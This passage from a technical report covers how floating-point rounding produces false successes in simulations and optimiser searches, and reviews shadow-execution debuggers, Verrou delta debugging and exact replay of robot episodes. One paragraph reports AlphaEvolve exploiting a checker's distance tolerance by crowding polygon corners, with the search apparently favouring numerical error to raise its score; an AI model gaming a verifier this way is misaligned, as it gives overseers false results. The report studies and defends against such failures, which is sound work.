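| 13 | 4.9974 | 4.9975 | 4.4297 |
| 14 | 4.9984 | 4.9999 | −7.8172 |
| 15 | 4.9991 | 5.0283 | 168.9392 |
| 17 | 4.9997 | 15.4206 | 100.0999 |
| 18 | 4.9998 | 72.5777 | 100.0050 |
| 20 | 4.9999 | 99.9037 | 100.0000 |
| 30 | 5.0000 | 100.0000 | 100.0000 |

At step 30 the two runs agree to about twelve digits, but both are wrong by a factor of twenty. Someone who raised the precision until the final results agreed would stop here and accept 100 as the answer.

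The explanation comes from writing each term as a ratio, x_n = y_(n+1)/y_n. This turns the rule into a linear one whose solutions are combinations of 3^n, 5^n and 100^n, so that

x_n = (α·3^(n+1) + β·5^(n+1) + γ·100^(n+1)) / (α·3^n + β·5^n + γ·100^n).

The starting values make α and β equal to 1 and γ exactly zero, which leaves 5 as the limit. Rounding makes γ slightly nonzero, and Kahan calculated it as about −7.3 × 10^-20 for the 53-bit run and 9.4 × 10^-24 for the 64-bit run. The ratio of 100^n to 5^n grows by a factor of 20 at every step, so the false 100^n term becomes as large as the 5^n term when |γ|·20^n reaches 1. That happens at n = 14.7 in 53 bits and n = 17.7 in 64 bits, which matches the table.

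The extra 11 bits delay the failure by only three steps. In quadruple precision it would come at about step 29, so all three formats would give 100 at step 80. Getting step 80 right takes more than 4.3 bits per step, or about 350 bits. Doubling the precision from 53 bits to 106 and then to 212 would give 100 every time.

Comparing whole trajectories reveals the problem because the two runs jump from 5 to 100 at different times. They differ by more than 1% from step 13 to step 19. They are almost the same before and after that, so a log of every tenth step would never show a difference above about 0.1%. A simulator should record every step, or at least the largest difference since the last record.

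Kahan also shows why raising the precision of the constants matters. In exact arithmetic, starting the sequence from x₁ = 4.25 and x₂ = 76/17 gives the same terms. But 76/17 has no finite binary expansion, and rounding it makes γ non-zero from the start. If a rerun copies the stored value, the sequence converges to 100 even in exact arithmetic, because 100 is the correct limit for that rounded value.

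The correct answer in this example is fragile because almost any disturbance sends the sequence to 100. If a plan's success meant staying below 10, a rerun with 400 bits would confirm success at step 80, while perturbed runs in binary64 would show failure. Both checks would be right, because the equations lead to success from exactly those starting values, but no real machine could reproduce those values closely enough.

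### G(x): the same wrong answer at almost every precision

Muller's recurrence gives the right answer at any chosen step if the precision is high enough. Kahan's function G(x) doesn't behave like that. It has three parts:

- Q(y) = |y − √(y² + 1)| − 1/(y + √(y² + 1))
- T(z) = (e^z − 1)/z, with T(0) = 1
- G(x) = T(Q(x)²)

In exact arithmetic, the two terms of Q are equal for every real y, so Q is zero and G is T(0), which is 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the terms usually differ slightly. Suppose Q comes out as 10^-16 in binary64. Its square, z, is 10^-32, and e^z is about 1 + 10^-32. The next binary64 number above 1 is 1 + 2.2 × 10^-16, so e^z rounds to exactly 1. The program then calculates (1 − 1)/10^-32 and returns 0.

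Higher precision doesn't help because all the sizes shrink together. With p bits, Q is roughly 2^-p and its square roughly 2^-2p, which is always far too small to change the number 1. Kahan calculated G for every whole number from 1 to 9,999 and found hardly any correct answers:

| Arithmetic | Correct answers out of 9,999 |
|---|---|
| 24 bits (binary32) | 3 |
| 53 bits (binary64) | 0 |
| 64 bits | 0 |
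| 12 decimal digits, on a pocket calculator | 2 |
| 64 decimal digits, in the algebra program DERIVE | 1 |
| 72 decimal digits, in DERIVE | 4 |
| 84 decimal digits, in DERIVE | 0 |

Other checks can also fail on this function. Rounding everything up can reveal the fault if e^z rises to the next number above 1, but many exponential routines return 1 when z is tiny, so the result doesn't change. Interval arithmetic gives intervals too wide to distinguish the faulty program from a correct one.

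The fault is only in T, and a better formula fixes it. Let w be the computed value of e^z. If w equals 1, the program returns 1, and otherwise it returns (w − 1)/log(w). Most mathematical libraries also have a function that calculates e^z − 1 accurately for small z. Raising the precision only inside T would also expose the fault. If Q stays in binary64 and T uses 200 bits, the computed value of e^z differs from 1 and the program returns the correct answer.

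A simulator could contain the same fault. A body with speed v and drag coefficient c travels v·(1 − e^(−ct))/c in a time step t, which approaches the drag-free distance v·t as c approaches zero. Suppose the program calculates c by subtracting two nearly equal numbers of order one, and the result is a single rounding error instead of zero. With a time step of 4 milliseconds, e^(−ct) rounds to 1, and the formula gives a distance of zero. The body does not move in binary32, binary64 or quadruple precision. If the plan passes because an object that should have rolled off a table stays in place, every rerun will reproduce the false success.

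Kahan designed the function G to defeat repeated runs at increasing precision, and he concedes that it isn't typical. Higher precision fixes real rounding problems so often that he would still use it wherever it is available.

### Optimiser results that failed an exact check

The clearest documented cases in which an optimiser's result failed a more precise check come from mathematics, where a finished construction is often simple enough to check exactly.

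Delcroix and Mohammadi (2026), in *The Elusive Relatively K-Unstable Delzant Octagon*, searched fifteen families of octagons for one that is relatively K-unstable, which a negative Donaldson–Futaki invariant would prove. Their numerical optimiser returned several octagons with negative values. When they reconstructed these candidates with exact fractions and repeated the calculation symbolically, the negative values disappeared. Because the test depends on the sign of the invariant, a small numerical error can produce a false success when the true value is just above zero.

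In *NeuralCert*, Roeling (2026) used neural networks to search for functions that improve a bound in Fourier analysis. Search paths that seemed to be improving kept leading to systems of equations with condition numbers of 10^17 to 10^18, where binary64 can't guarantee a single correct digit. Recalculating the candidates in multiple precision showed that the improvements were false. This is direct evidence for the earlier concern that a long search will favour regions where numerical errors raise the score, even if no one intends it to.

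An exact check can fail for reasons other than rounding. In a different problem, Roeling's search produced a score above 8 that did not change on finer grids and was below the known theoretical ceiling. Exact reconstruction still failed, because the program had been approximating an integral inconsistently. Rerunning the same approximation in higher precision could have reproduced the false score.

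Tolerances create another kind of false success. In *math discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao describes asking AlphaEvolve for a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The first checking program accepted distances that matched within a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot, so their distances differed by less than that tolerance. The polygon would have passed again if the check had used more digits but the same tolerance. Tao's remedy is a conservative check, such as one that uses exact or interval arithmetic.

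Georgiev and colleagues replaced the score for this polygon problem with one that divides the mismatch in distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the corners together no longer improves the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner has four. For a problem in Fourier analysis, they compared a fast floating-point checker, which they call leaky, with a slower, more reliable one that uses exact fractions. Defining the check for a related sphere-packing problem required extended precision and exact fractions.

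### Circle packings checked without a tolerance

In the 26-circle packing problem, an overlap tolerance of 10^-6 lets a program enlarge every radius by half that amount, provided the checker applies a similar tolerance at the walls. This adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii. Some searches include the tolerance in their instructions. For a similar problem with 21 circles in a rectangle, *SpecEvo* (2026) prints guidance to keep the centres apart by at least the sum of the radii "minus the tolerance".

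Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, avoids the allowance entirely. Agarwal writes each coordinate and radius with 50 decimal places and treats it as an exact fraction. Each circle has to satisfy four conditions to stay inside the square, and each of the 325 pairs has to satisfy

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)².

Comparing squares avoids square roots, so a program can check all 429 conditions using only whole-number arithmetic. The packing satisfies them all, and its radii add up to 2.635983084917607…. This proves that the packing is valid, though not that it is the best possible.

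*EvoDuet* (2026) reports a sum of 2.635983084918461 for the same problem, about 8.5 × 10^-13 higher. An overlap of 7 × 10^-14 between every touching pair would explain the excess and is a plausible error for a numerical optimiser, but a very slightly better packing could also explain it. Running Agarwal's test on the EvoDuet coordinates would show whether the circles overlap.

### What exact checking can offer a simulated plan

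Some optimised results come with an exact check from the start. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a bound, since overtaken, that an optimiser found in floating point. A separate program then converted the solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Logarithms have no exact fractional value, so the program replaced each with a fraction rounded in the direction that kept the bound valid.

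Interval arithmetic can similarly cover a whole range of inputs. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) used it to prove error bounds for formulas that an evolutionary search had tested only at selected points. The method divides the range into small pieces because interval arithmetic gives much tighter bounds over smaller ranges.

*A minimum witness for the 3/2 configuration-linear-program gap in two-weight graph balancing* (2026) points out that anyone can check a stored solution, but a solver's answer of "infeasible" leaves nothing to check, so every such case had to be solved again in exact fractions. The same applies when a planner reports that no safe route exists.

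A simulated plan falls between these cases. The recorded actions are easy to store, but checking them means running the simulator again, and exact fractions soon grow too long to be practical. Multiplying two fractions roughly adds their lengths, so a calculation that squares its state doubles the number of digits at every step. A 24-bit starting value would need about 26 billion bits after thirty steps. Sines and square roots usually can't be written as exact fractions.

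The final success check is usually much simpler than the simulation before it. Every finite floating-point number is an exact fraction, so a program can take the recorded final state and test without rounding whether the can lies within 5 cm of its mark, by comparing squared distances as Agarwal does. If the exact test rejects the state, the success was false whatever happened earlier in the run. If it accepts the state, the trajectory still needs a rerun in higher precision, because the test doesn't detect rounding errors in the steps that produced that state.

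## Tracking higher-precision values within a single run

A rerun in higher precision produces a second trajectory, and the team then has to find where it diverged from the first. Shadow execution compares the two precisions during a single run. For each floating-point number, the tool keeps a higher-precision version, called the shadow value, and repeats every operation on the shadow values. Unlike Monte Carlo arithmetic, shadow execution does not change the program's own numbers, so the run should still reproduce the recorded success.

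### A three-line program with shadows

Suppose a binary32 simulator models a can on a conveyor belt. The can is at x = 10 m, and the belt carries it 0.4 micrometres in each 4-millisecond step. The simulator calculates the new position and the distance moved, then tests whether that distance is zero. If it is, the simulator puts the can to sleep, a common way to save time by setting an object's speed to zero and no longer updating it.

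| Program line | Original (binary32) | Shadow (binary64) |
|---|---|---|
| new = x + 0.0000004 | 10 | 10.0000004 |
| moved = new − x | 0 | 0.0000004 |
| is moved > 0? | no | yes |

Near 10, neighbouring binary32 numbers are about 0.95 micrometres apart, so the first addition rounds the movement away. This leaves a relative difference of 4 × 10^-8 between the original value and its shadow, which is less than one unit roundoff. The subtraction raises the difference to 100%, and the comparison on the third line then gives different results for the two values.

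Most tools compare the two values only at selected points, such as when the program prints a result, stores a number in memory or reaches a conditional branch. Reporting every difference would overwhelm the user with harmless ones.

### FpDebug and Herbgrind

Benz, Hildebrandt and Hack published FpDebug, an early tool of this kind, in 2012. It runs compiled programs under Valgrind, as Verrou does, and gives each number a 120-bit shadow value by default. It reports errors instruction by instruction, whether or not they affect the program's output.

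*Finding Root Causes of Floating Point Error* (Sanchez-Stern, Panchekha and colleagues, 2018) introduced Herbgrind, which also uses Valgrind but keeps 1,000-bit shadow values by default. Herbgrind checks outputs, branches and conversions to whole numbers, and reports an inaccurate operation only if its error reaches one of these points.

One of Herbgrind's test programs was a controller that repeatedly adjusts a quantity to keep it at a fixed value. Its loop advanced a clock by 0.2 seconds per pass and ran while the clock was below 10. It should have made 50 passes but made 51, because fifty additions of 0.2 in binary64 give a total about 3.5 × 10^-15 below 10. The higher-precision shadow clock had reached 10, so Herbgrind reported the comparison and traced the error to the addition. The developers fixed the loop by counting passes in whole numbers and multiplying the count by 0.2.

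Herbgrind could easily have missed a similar bug. A shadow starts from the number stored in the program, and binary64 stores 0.2 slightly too high but 0.3 slightly too low. If the clock advances by 0.3 and the limit is 3, the original and the shadow are both just below 3 after ten passes. Both values lead to an eleventh pass, so Herbgrind reports no disagreement. A full rerun that reads 0.3 again from its decimal text can avoid this problem.

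### NSan: doubled precision in the compiler

Courbet (2021), in *NSan*, moved the shadow calculations into code added by the LLVM compiler, which Verificarlo also uses. Binary32 numbers get binary64 shadows, and binary64 numbers get quadruple-precision ones. NSan compares each number with its shadow at function calls, returns and stores. It also checks that each comparison in the program gives the same result when made with the shadows.

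Checking fewer points makes the reports much shorter. Courbet summed a long list of random numbers, first in the ordinary way and then with Kahan's compensated summation. FpDebug reported about a million discrepancies in each case. The largest discrepancy for the compensated sum was a relative error of about 10^28 in the correction term, although the sum itself was accurate to 3.3 × 10^-8. NSan, which checks fewer points, gave one warning for the ordinary sum and none for the compensated one.

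Courbet also ran both tools on programs from SPECfp2006, a standard benchmark suite, and counted the instructions with a relative error above 10^-5:

| Program | FpDebug | FpDebug, excluding the mathematical library | NSan |
|---|---|---|---|
| milc | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| namd | 100 | 72 | 415 |
| soplex | 53 | 50 | 2 |
| povray | at least 772 | at least 230 | 1,182 |
| lbm | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| sphinx3 | 383 | 27 | 22 |

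NSan's high count for namd comes partly from reporting each line of a repeated block separately. In povray, NSan found a loop that adds numbers of very different sizes. FpDebug missed this loop, probably because it doesn't handle some vector instructions. Courbet had no exact reference for these programs and inspected only a sample of the warnings, so the table doesn't give a miss rate for either tool.

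Whether some warnings matter depends on how the program uses the number. One benchmark program stops with an error if two values differ by more than 0.00001. When the values are almost equal, FpDebug reports a huge relative error in their difference, but the check depends only on the difference's absolute size. Many success checks have this form, so a team should compare the absolute difference between a result and its shadow value with the margin.

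Doubling the precision doesn't guarantee an accurate shadow value, and Courbet accepts that NSan misses some unstable calculations. It would usually miss the error in Kahan's function G, although a check on the intermediate value Q might still give a warning.

Code compiled without NSan is a more common source of misses. When such code returns a number, NSan creates a new shadow from it, which starts with no error. If a closed-source collision library updates every position at each step, the shadows restart each time and never show the error that builds up over the run.

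NSan is now part of LLVM. Its code, in LLVM's *NumericalStabilitySanitizer.cpp*, still refers readers to Courbet's paper for the details.

### Storing the error instead of the value

A shadow can also hold only the error, the difference between the computed number and the exact one. Chowdhary and Nagarakatte (2022), in *Fast Shadow Execution for Debugging Numerical Errors using Error Free Transformations*, used this approach in EFTSanitizer. The rounding error of an addition is itself a floating-point number, and a few ordinary operations can recover it exactly. For the can on the belt, the steps in binary32 are:

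1. Add 10 and 0.0000004, which gives 10.
2. Subtract 10 from the result to find how much of the small number survived. The answer is 0.
3. Subtract that 0 from the result to find how much of the large number survived. The answer is 10.
4. Add up what each number lost. The 10 lost nothing and the small number lost 0.0000004, so the rounding error is 0.0000004.

A separate error term can sometimes preserve information that would otherwise require a very long number. In binary64, 1 + 1.7 × 10^308 − 1.7 × 10^308 gives 0 instead of 1. A shadow value that stores the whole intermediate sum needs at least 1,024 bits to keep the 1, whereas EFTSanitizer stores the 1 in an error term.

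EFTSanitizer can also start tracking partway through a run, for example just before a robot closes its gripper. This saves time on long simulations but misses any rounding error that occurred earlier.

### Explanifloat: condition numbers as a warning

Short shadows can contain the same error as the program's own result. For example, √(x + 1) − √x should be about 5 × 10^-51 when x = 10^100. Binary64 gives 0, and so does double-double arithmetic, which represents each value as the sum of two binary64 numbers. A tool that only compares these two results would miss the error.

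Explanifloat, the debugger that Kulkarni and Panchekha present in *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging*, uses double-double shadows but judges rounding by the condition number of each operation. For a function f with input x, this is

Γ = |x · f′(x) / f(x)|,

the factor by which the operation multiplies a small relative error in x. For a subtraction x − y, the factor for an error in x is |x / (x − y)|, which becomes very large when the two numbers are close. In the conveyor example it is 10 / 0.0000004, or 25 million. The new position has a relative error of 4 × 10^-8, and multiplying the two gives 1, the 100% error in the distance moved.

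Other operations also magnify errors for certain inputs. A logarithm does so when its input is near 1, and a sine does so when its input is very large or close to a non-zero multiple of π. Explanifloat reports the two sine problems separately because their remedies differ.

A large condition number shows only that an operation would magnify an error in its inputs, not that the inputs contain one. The earlier difference between two motor counts, 9,633,812 − 9,633,792, has a condition number of about 480,000, but it is exact if the counts are exact. Explanifloat makes an exception for constants written in the program, but counts loaded from a file would still cause a false alarm. Explanifloat can also miss errors when condition numbers are moderate. In one test, it missed an error in a sum of four numbers because the condition number was about 45 and the warning threshold was 64. A threshold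 of 32 would have caught the error.

Condition numbers do not work for overflow and underflow, so Explanifloat also stores the sign and logarithm of each value. For √(1 + x²) with x = 10^300, the square overflows to infinity in binary64, but the stored logarithm still represents a value of about 10^600. The square root should be about 10^300, but the program returns infinity, so Explanifloat gives a warning. It gives no warning for 1 + 1/e^x when e^x overflows, because the program correctly returns 1.

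### Test results and the newest debugger

Explanifloat still gives many false alarms, and its shadows have limited precision. RePo, which He and Panchekha describe in *Accurate Residues for Floating-Point Debugging*, goes back to error terms and improves on EFTSanitizer. They first corrected two sign mistakes in EFTSanitizer's code, one of which made it add the errors of two numbers when the program subtracted the numbers. They also restored the product of the two input errors, which EFTSanitizer leaves out of multiplications.

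More accurate formulas don't solve the square-root problem. When x = 10^99, each square root has an error of about 10^32, and these errors differ by only 1.6 × 10^-50. Binary64 can't hold such a small difference alongside such a large number, so RePo's first run computes an error of zero for the subtraction. RePo detects the suspicious cancellation and runs the program again, ignoring the rounding errors of the two square roots, which reveals the small difference. A third run restores the large errors and inserts the small difference where it belongs. The program's own numbers stay the same in all three runs, but the method works only if the program performs identical operations each time.

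| Tool | Test set | Errors found or missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FpDebug | Six SPECfp2006 programs, in Courbet's tests | Miss rate not measured | Included all 140 warnings on milc |
| Herbgrind | 86 small programs from the FPBench suite | Found significant error in 29 of the 30 programs that had it | Not counted for this suite |
| NSan | Seven SPECfp2006 programs | Miss rate not measured | Some found, but no overall rate |
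| Explanifloat | 546 short calculations with up to 256 inputs each | Caught 96.1% of cases with significant error | 20% of warnings |
| RePo, first run only | 44 scientific programs | False or missing reports on 4 programs | Counted together with misses |

On the Explanifloat test set, comparing values with double-double shadows caught 65.4% of the errors, and 43.5% of the warnings were false. Calculating the condition numbers in arbitrary precision instead caught 98.1% of the errors, and 16.8% of the warnings were false, so the double-double shadows lost little accuracy. However, the calculations in the test set averaged fewer than ten operations each, and a simulator performs millions.

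RePo rarely needed extra runs on the 44 scientific programs. For a harder test, He and Panchekha used 169 examples, mostly from textbooks and papers on numerical analysis. The first run gave false reports or omitted correct ones on 34 of them. Extra runs reduced the number of these mistakes on 25 and eliminated them on 8. RePo averaged 3.6 extra runs across all 169 examples, with a limit of 20.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) notes that tools of this kind depend on comprehensive tests and often need an expert to interpret the results. The need for comprehensive tests is a smaller problem for a recorded success, because the team already has the run it wants to check. Interpreting the results is harder, because each tool's warning threshold is unrelated to the task. For a position near 10 m, NSan's default threshold corresponds to 0.1 mm.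 The threshold in RePo's tests corresponds to 6.25 cm, far more than the 1 mm margin of the can in the earlier example. RePo also gives no warnings for overflow, so it would not detect a fault like the one in Feldt's aircraft brakes.

### Code that works at only one precision

All 140 of FpDebug's warnings on milc were false alarms from the mathematical library, where the higher-precision shadow values were wrong. Libraries contain precision-specific operations, which work only at the precision they were written for.

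A common example is rounding a binary64 number to the nearest whole number by adding 1.5 × 2^52 and then subtracting it. Binary64 numbers of that size are 1 apart, so the addition rounds to a whole number. Wang and He (2018), in *Empirical Research and Automatic Processing Method of Precision-specific Operation*, traced this trick inside the exponential function. For an input of 0.45, the number to round is 0.649, and binary64 correctly gives 1. A 120-bit shadow value keeps the fraction, so the result is still 0.649, and the tool reports a 54% error even though the step worked as intended.

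The error in the shadow value can then spread to the final result. Wang and He calculated e^(−0.0277) in binary64 and got 0.972680127073, which is correct to all twelve digits. When they raised every step inside the function to higher precision, they got 0.972681569709, which is wrong from the sixth digit. A full rerun has the same problem if it only changes the number type throughout a library.

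Their detection method runs a function on at least 1,000 inputs and compares each operation's result with its 120-bit shadow value. Ordinary cancellation produces large errors only for particular inputs, whereas a precision-specific operation produces them for most inputs. The method therefore flags an operation if its relative error exceeds a set limit on more than a chosen percentage of the inputs, set between 50% and 70%. The repair runs that operation in the original precision and continues in higher precision afterwards.

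Wang and He tested 54 functions from the GNU C library and found precision-specific operations in 24 of them. The method found 73% to 96% of these operations, depending on the error limit, and about a quarter of the operations it flagged were ordinary. The repair made the exponential function more accurate for every input they tested. But it raised the average relative error of the inverse cosine from about 10^-19 to 6 × 10^-11, possibly because it lowered the precision of an ordinary operation.

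Using this method on a whole simulator would be risky. When a can rests on a table, the gap between them is a difference of nearly equal numbers at almost every step, so its relative error is nearly always large. The method could misclassify this real rounding problem as a deliberate trick, and the repair would then keep the check from detecting it.

Newer tools mostly avoid the problem by treating library functions as single operations. When a program calls the binary32 cosine, NSan uses the binary64 cosine to compute the shadow value. Herbgrind similarly replaces calls to common functions. RePo detects the trick with 1.5 × 2^52 and ignores its rounding errors. A simulator's own code can contain other tricks that no tool detects.

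### The shadow follows the original branch

The third line of the conveyor example shows the main limit for plans and policies. The can does not move in the original numbers, so the simulator puts it to sleep and sets its speed to zero. This also sets the shadow speed to zero, so the shadow position stays at 10.0000004 m for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the plan succeeds if the can is still within 5 cm of the 10 m mark after ten minutes. The original and its shadow, which differ by less than a micrometre, both pass. But in a full binary64 run, the can would move 6 cm along the belt at 0.1 mm per second, and the plan would fail. The only sign of this in the shadowed run is a report that a comparison should have gone the other way.

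The shadow calculation can't take the other branch, because it would then perform different instructions from the original, and the tool would no longer have an original number to compare with each shadow value. Herbgrind, NSan and RePo stay on the original path. Chowdhary and Nagarakatte (2021), in *Parallel Shadow Execution to Accelerate the Debugging of Numerical Errors*, keep their shadows on it even when several processor cores share the work. The final shadow value therefore shows what more precise arithmetic would give if every branch stayed the same, much like CADNA's digit count after an unstable branch.

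A reported branch doesn't prove that the plan would fail, either. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues ran Herbgrind on Triangle, a program that divides shapes into triangles and uses correction terms to recover rounding errors. Herbgrind recognised 211 of the 225 correction terms that looked inaccurate. The other 14 caused false alarms because Triangle tests whether the correction is too large and, if so, repeats the calculation another way. In exact arithmetic the correction is zero, so the shadow comparison doesn't match a branch the program takes for good reason.

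When a policy controls the robot, the results also depend on whether the tool covers the policy's neural network. If it does, the network calculates a shadow action from the shadow state, and feedback can correct small differences as in a closed-loop rerun. If the network runs in a library that the tool doesn't cover, the shadow robot receives the original actions, which can cause the same false alarms as an open-loop replay.

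The team needs a full rerun in higher precision to see where the other branch leads. In 2013, Bao and Zhang built a tool that watches for rounding errors likely to change a branch or a whole number and reruns the program in higher precision when it finds one. According to Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, more than 80% to 90% of its alarms were false, but this is acceptable when an alarm only triggers another run. The rerun would show the can on the belt moving past the 5 cm limit.

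## Finding the operation that decided the outcome

A flip shows that the arithmetic can change a verdict, but not which of the simulator's millions of operations matter. The team needs to know this because a fragile plan and a faulty simulator need different remedies. Verrou has two ways to search for the cause, and both compare runs with different rounding. For robot benchmarks, a recent study traced a fault to a single constant by replaying recorded episodes exactly.

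### Comparing which lines ran

Route planners show why branches are a good place to start. *A Case Study on Numerical Analysis of a Path Computation Algorithm* (Boussu, Kosmatov and Védrine, 2024) examines a planner from Thales with more than 6,200 lines of C++. The planner spreads a wave over a grid (200 by 200 points in realistic tests) and always continues from the waiting point with the earliest arrival time. If two arrival times are almost equal, rounding can decide which point comes first. Converting to whole numbers is just as risky, because a value near 100 can become 99 or 100, and the planner may then continue with a different part of the grid.

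Coverage comparison is a way to look for such branches. A coverage tool counts how often each line of a program runs. The user collects these counts once with ordinary rounding and at least once with random rounding, then looks for lines whose counts differ.

EDF's slides from 2019 show the method on Code_aster. One test passed with ordinary rounding and failed in all three runs with random directed rounding. Its results agreed to only three decimal digits, compared with nine or ten for the other tests on the slide. The counts differed in a function that averages two areas, a₁ and a₂:

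| Part of the function | Ordinary run | Perturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| Times called | 120 | 120 |
| If a₁ = a₂, return a₁ | 13 | 4 |
| Otherwise, return (a₂ − a₁) / (log a₂ − log a₁) | 107 | 116 |

The formula works well for clearly different areas but badly for nearly equal ones. Suppose a₁ is 10 and a₂ is the next binary64 number above it. Their logarithms differ by 1.8 × 10^-16, but binary64 numbers near 2.3 are 4.4 × 10^-16 apart, so even with correctly rounded logarithms the computed difference is either 0 or 4.4 × 10^-16. The function then returns infinity or 4, respectively, when the average should be 10. The ordinary run mostly avoids this because the two areas are exactly equal more often, but another compiler or processor could easily change that.

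Coverage totals don't show which difference between two runs came first. The earliest difference is usually the informative one, but many later lines also get different counts once the runs have diverged. Totals can also match when the runs took a branch equally often but at different steps. According to EDF's manual, Verrou can produce its own counts for short blocks of machine instructions and save them at chosen moments, which recovers some of the timing.

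Coverage also doesn't show whether the two sides of a branch lead to different outcomes. To check this, Boussu and colleagues use FLDLib, a library that runs a marked section of code once for each path that numerical errors could make it take, then merges the results and continues. Because the programmer has to mark the sections, the approach suits a few suspicious branches better than a whole physics engine.

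### Delta debugging

If rounding damages a result without changing which branches the program takes, the line counts stay the same. Delta debugging, a search method that Andreas Zeller published in 1999, can still find the source of the error. It looks for a small set of functions or lines that changes the outcome when Verrou perturbs rounding only in that set.

The user writes two scripts. One runs the program under Verrou, and the other checks whether the result is acceptable. For a simulated plan, the second script can be the success check.

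EDF's slides include a search over 26 functions, numbered here in the order of the list:

| Trial | Functions perturbed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Acceptable |
| 2 | 1–26 | Not acceptable |
| 3 | 1–13 | Not acceptable |
| 4 | 1–7 | Acceptable |
| 5 | 8–13 | Not acceptable |
| End of search | 8, 15, 19, 25 and 26 | Listed as unstable |

Trials 3 to 5 narrow the search to six functions, one of which, number 8, is on the final list. The other four unstable functions were in the half that trial 3 left out, so a bisection that stopped at the first culprit would have missed them. Verrou's default algorithm removes each culprit it finds and searches the rest again, until it can perturb everything that remains without spoiling the result.

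Sometimes the outcome flips only when two functions are perturbed at once, one from each half of the list. Perturbing either half alone then causes no flip, so the algorithm divides the list more finely and tries leaving out one piece at a time. Verrou can instead search for the largest set it can perturb without causing a flip. Sohier and colleagues note that the code outside that set is a good candidate for correction.

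The search can work on source lines, on the chain of calls that led to an operation, or on periods of time. Searching by time is especially useful for a simulator. If the program prints its step number, Verrou can treat the code that runs between two printed lines as one item and find the steps at which noise changes the verdict. A team can also chain searches to find the function, then the line, then the period of time. In the Code_aster test, a search by line pointed to a loop that multiplies a matrix by a vector, which coverage comparison had not singled out. After a search, Verrou can perturb only certain operations in the code it found, such as subtractions, which helps identify cancellation.

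By default, the search accepts a set of functions as stable after five successful runs. This is enough if the noise nearly always changes the outcome, but not if it rarely does. If noise in the responsible function changes the outcome half the time, five runs detect it with a probability of 97%. If it does so 10% of the time, the probability is only 41%, and a search that must detect the function in five separate trials succeeds about once in a hundred attempts. At that 10% rate, a single trial needs 44 runs to detect the function with a probability of 99%.

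A more sensitive comparison script often works better. It could reject a run if the can's final position moves by more than 0.1 mm or the list of contacts changes. Such differences are usually far more common than flips. The search then finds whatever causes these differences, so the team still has to confirm that the cause also affects the verdict.

Courbet objects that delta debugging is a general method poorly adapted to numerical problems, and that writing the configuration is a significant burden on the user. A tool with shadow values can directly identify the instruction that introduced an error. This is a strong argument for inaccurate numbers, but delta debugging has an advantage for verdicts. Each trial follows whatever branches the perturbed numbers lead to, so it tests whether noise in a function changes the outcome.

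The function that delta debugging finds may be accurate. In the Europlexus example, any function that nudged the column sideways could decide which way it buckled. Delta debugging would probably list several such functions, even if all of them were accurate. The fault lay in the test case, which was perfectly symmetrical.

### Replaying a robot episode exactly

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues used a different approach to find out why robot policies were failing in simulation. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step of an episode and can replay the episode bit for bit or with one setting changed. It looks for contact artifacts, which are sudden motions at a contact that neither the robot nor gravity can explain.

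PhysX keeps internal information about contacts from one step to the next, so a replay from a state saved during contact may differ from the original, as NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* warns. For an exact replay, NVIDIA advises restarting from the beginning. SimuGuard does this by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying the recorded motor commands from the first step.

Replays can also differ from the original run if other hidden values are not restored. On the LIBERO benchmark, which uses the MuJoCo engine, all 400 replays were exact when SimuGuard restored the contact solver's starting guess at each step. When it did not, none of 33 replays was exact. RoboTwin's success check reads the commanded gripper opening. When Zhou and colleagues restored that value, all 12 replays gave the recorded verdict, but only 7 did when they left it out.

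The timing of a change is just as important. Zhou and colleagues limited how fast PhysX separates overlapping objects. On the Place Can Basket task, applying this limit from the first step rescued 19 of the 21 failures with an artifact, but also both failures without one, so they couldn't conclude from a rescue that an artifact had caused the failure. They therefore waited until 0.1 seconds before the first artifact to switch settings, and confirmed that everything up to that moment matched the recording.

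| Change, made 0.1 s before the artifact | Failures rescued, out of 21 | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Contact offset (the distance at which PhysX starts checking for contact) cut from 10 mm to 1 mm | 19 | 0.91 m/s |
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 | 11.20 m/s |

Changing the can's mass turned two thirds of the failures into passes, but the speeds show that the can still shot away, though more slowly. Someone who looked only at the verdicts might have blamed the mass. A changed verdict is weak evidence about the cause unless a measurement closer to the fault also changes.

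### From a thrown can to one constant

In one Place Can Basket episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot wasn't touching it. PhysX had reported a 27.5 mm overlap between the can and the basket wall, but they were 21 mm apart at the start of that step, and at 0.2 m/s the can could have moved only 0.8 mm.

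This case was typical. Across 99 artifacts on the task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm. PhysX tries to remove an overlap within one step, which takes a speed of 5.4 m/s for an overlap of 21.5 mm.

Zhou and colleagues traced the false contact in three stages. The recordings showed that the objects hadn't moved into each other, so the engine must have calculated the contact wrongly. They then reran the simulation from one step before the artifact, and the false contact disappeared when they either cleared PhysX's stored contact information or reduced the contact offset. Finally, they ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions, got the same false contact, and followed the calculation through the code.

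PhysX measures the distance between two convex shapes with GJK, a standard algorithm that uses points, line segments and triangles to close in on the nearest points. A triangle whose corners lie almost in a line can cause numerical trouble, so PhysX rejects it. In version 5.3.1, it rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2^-23.

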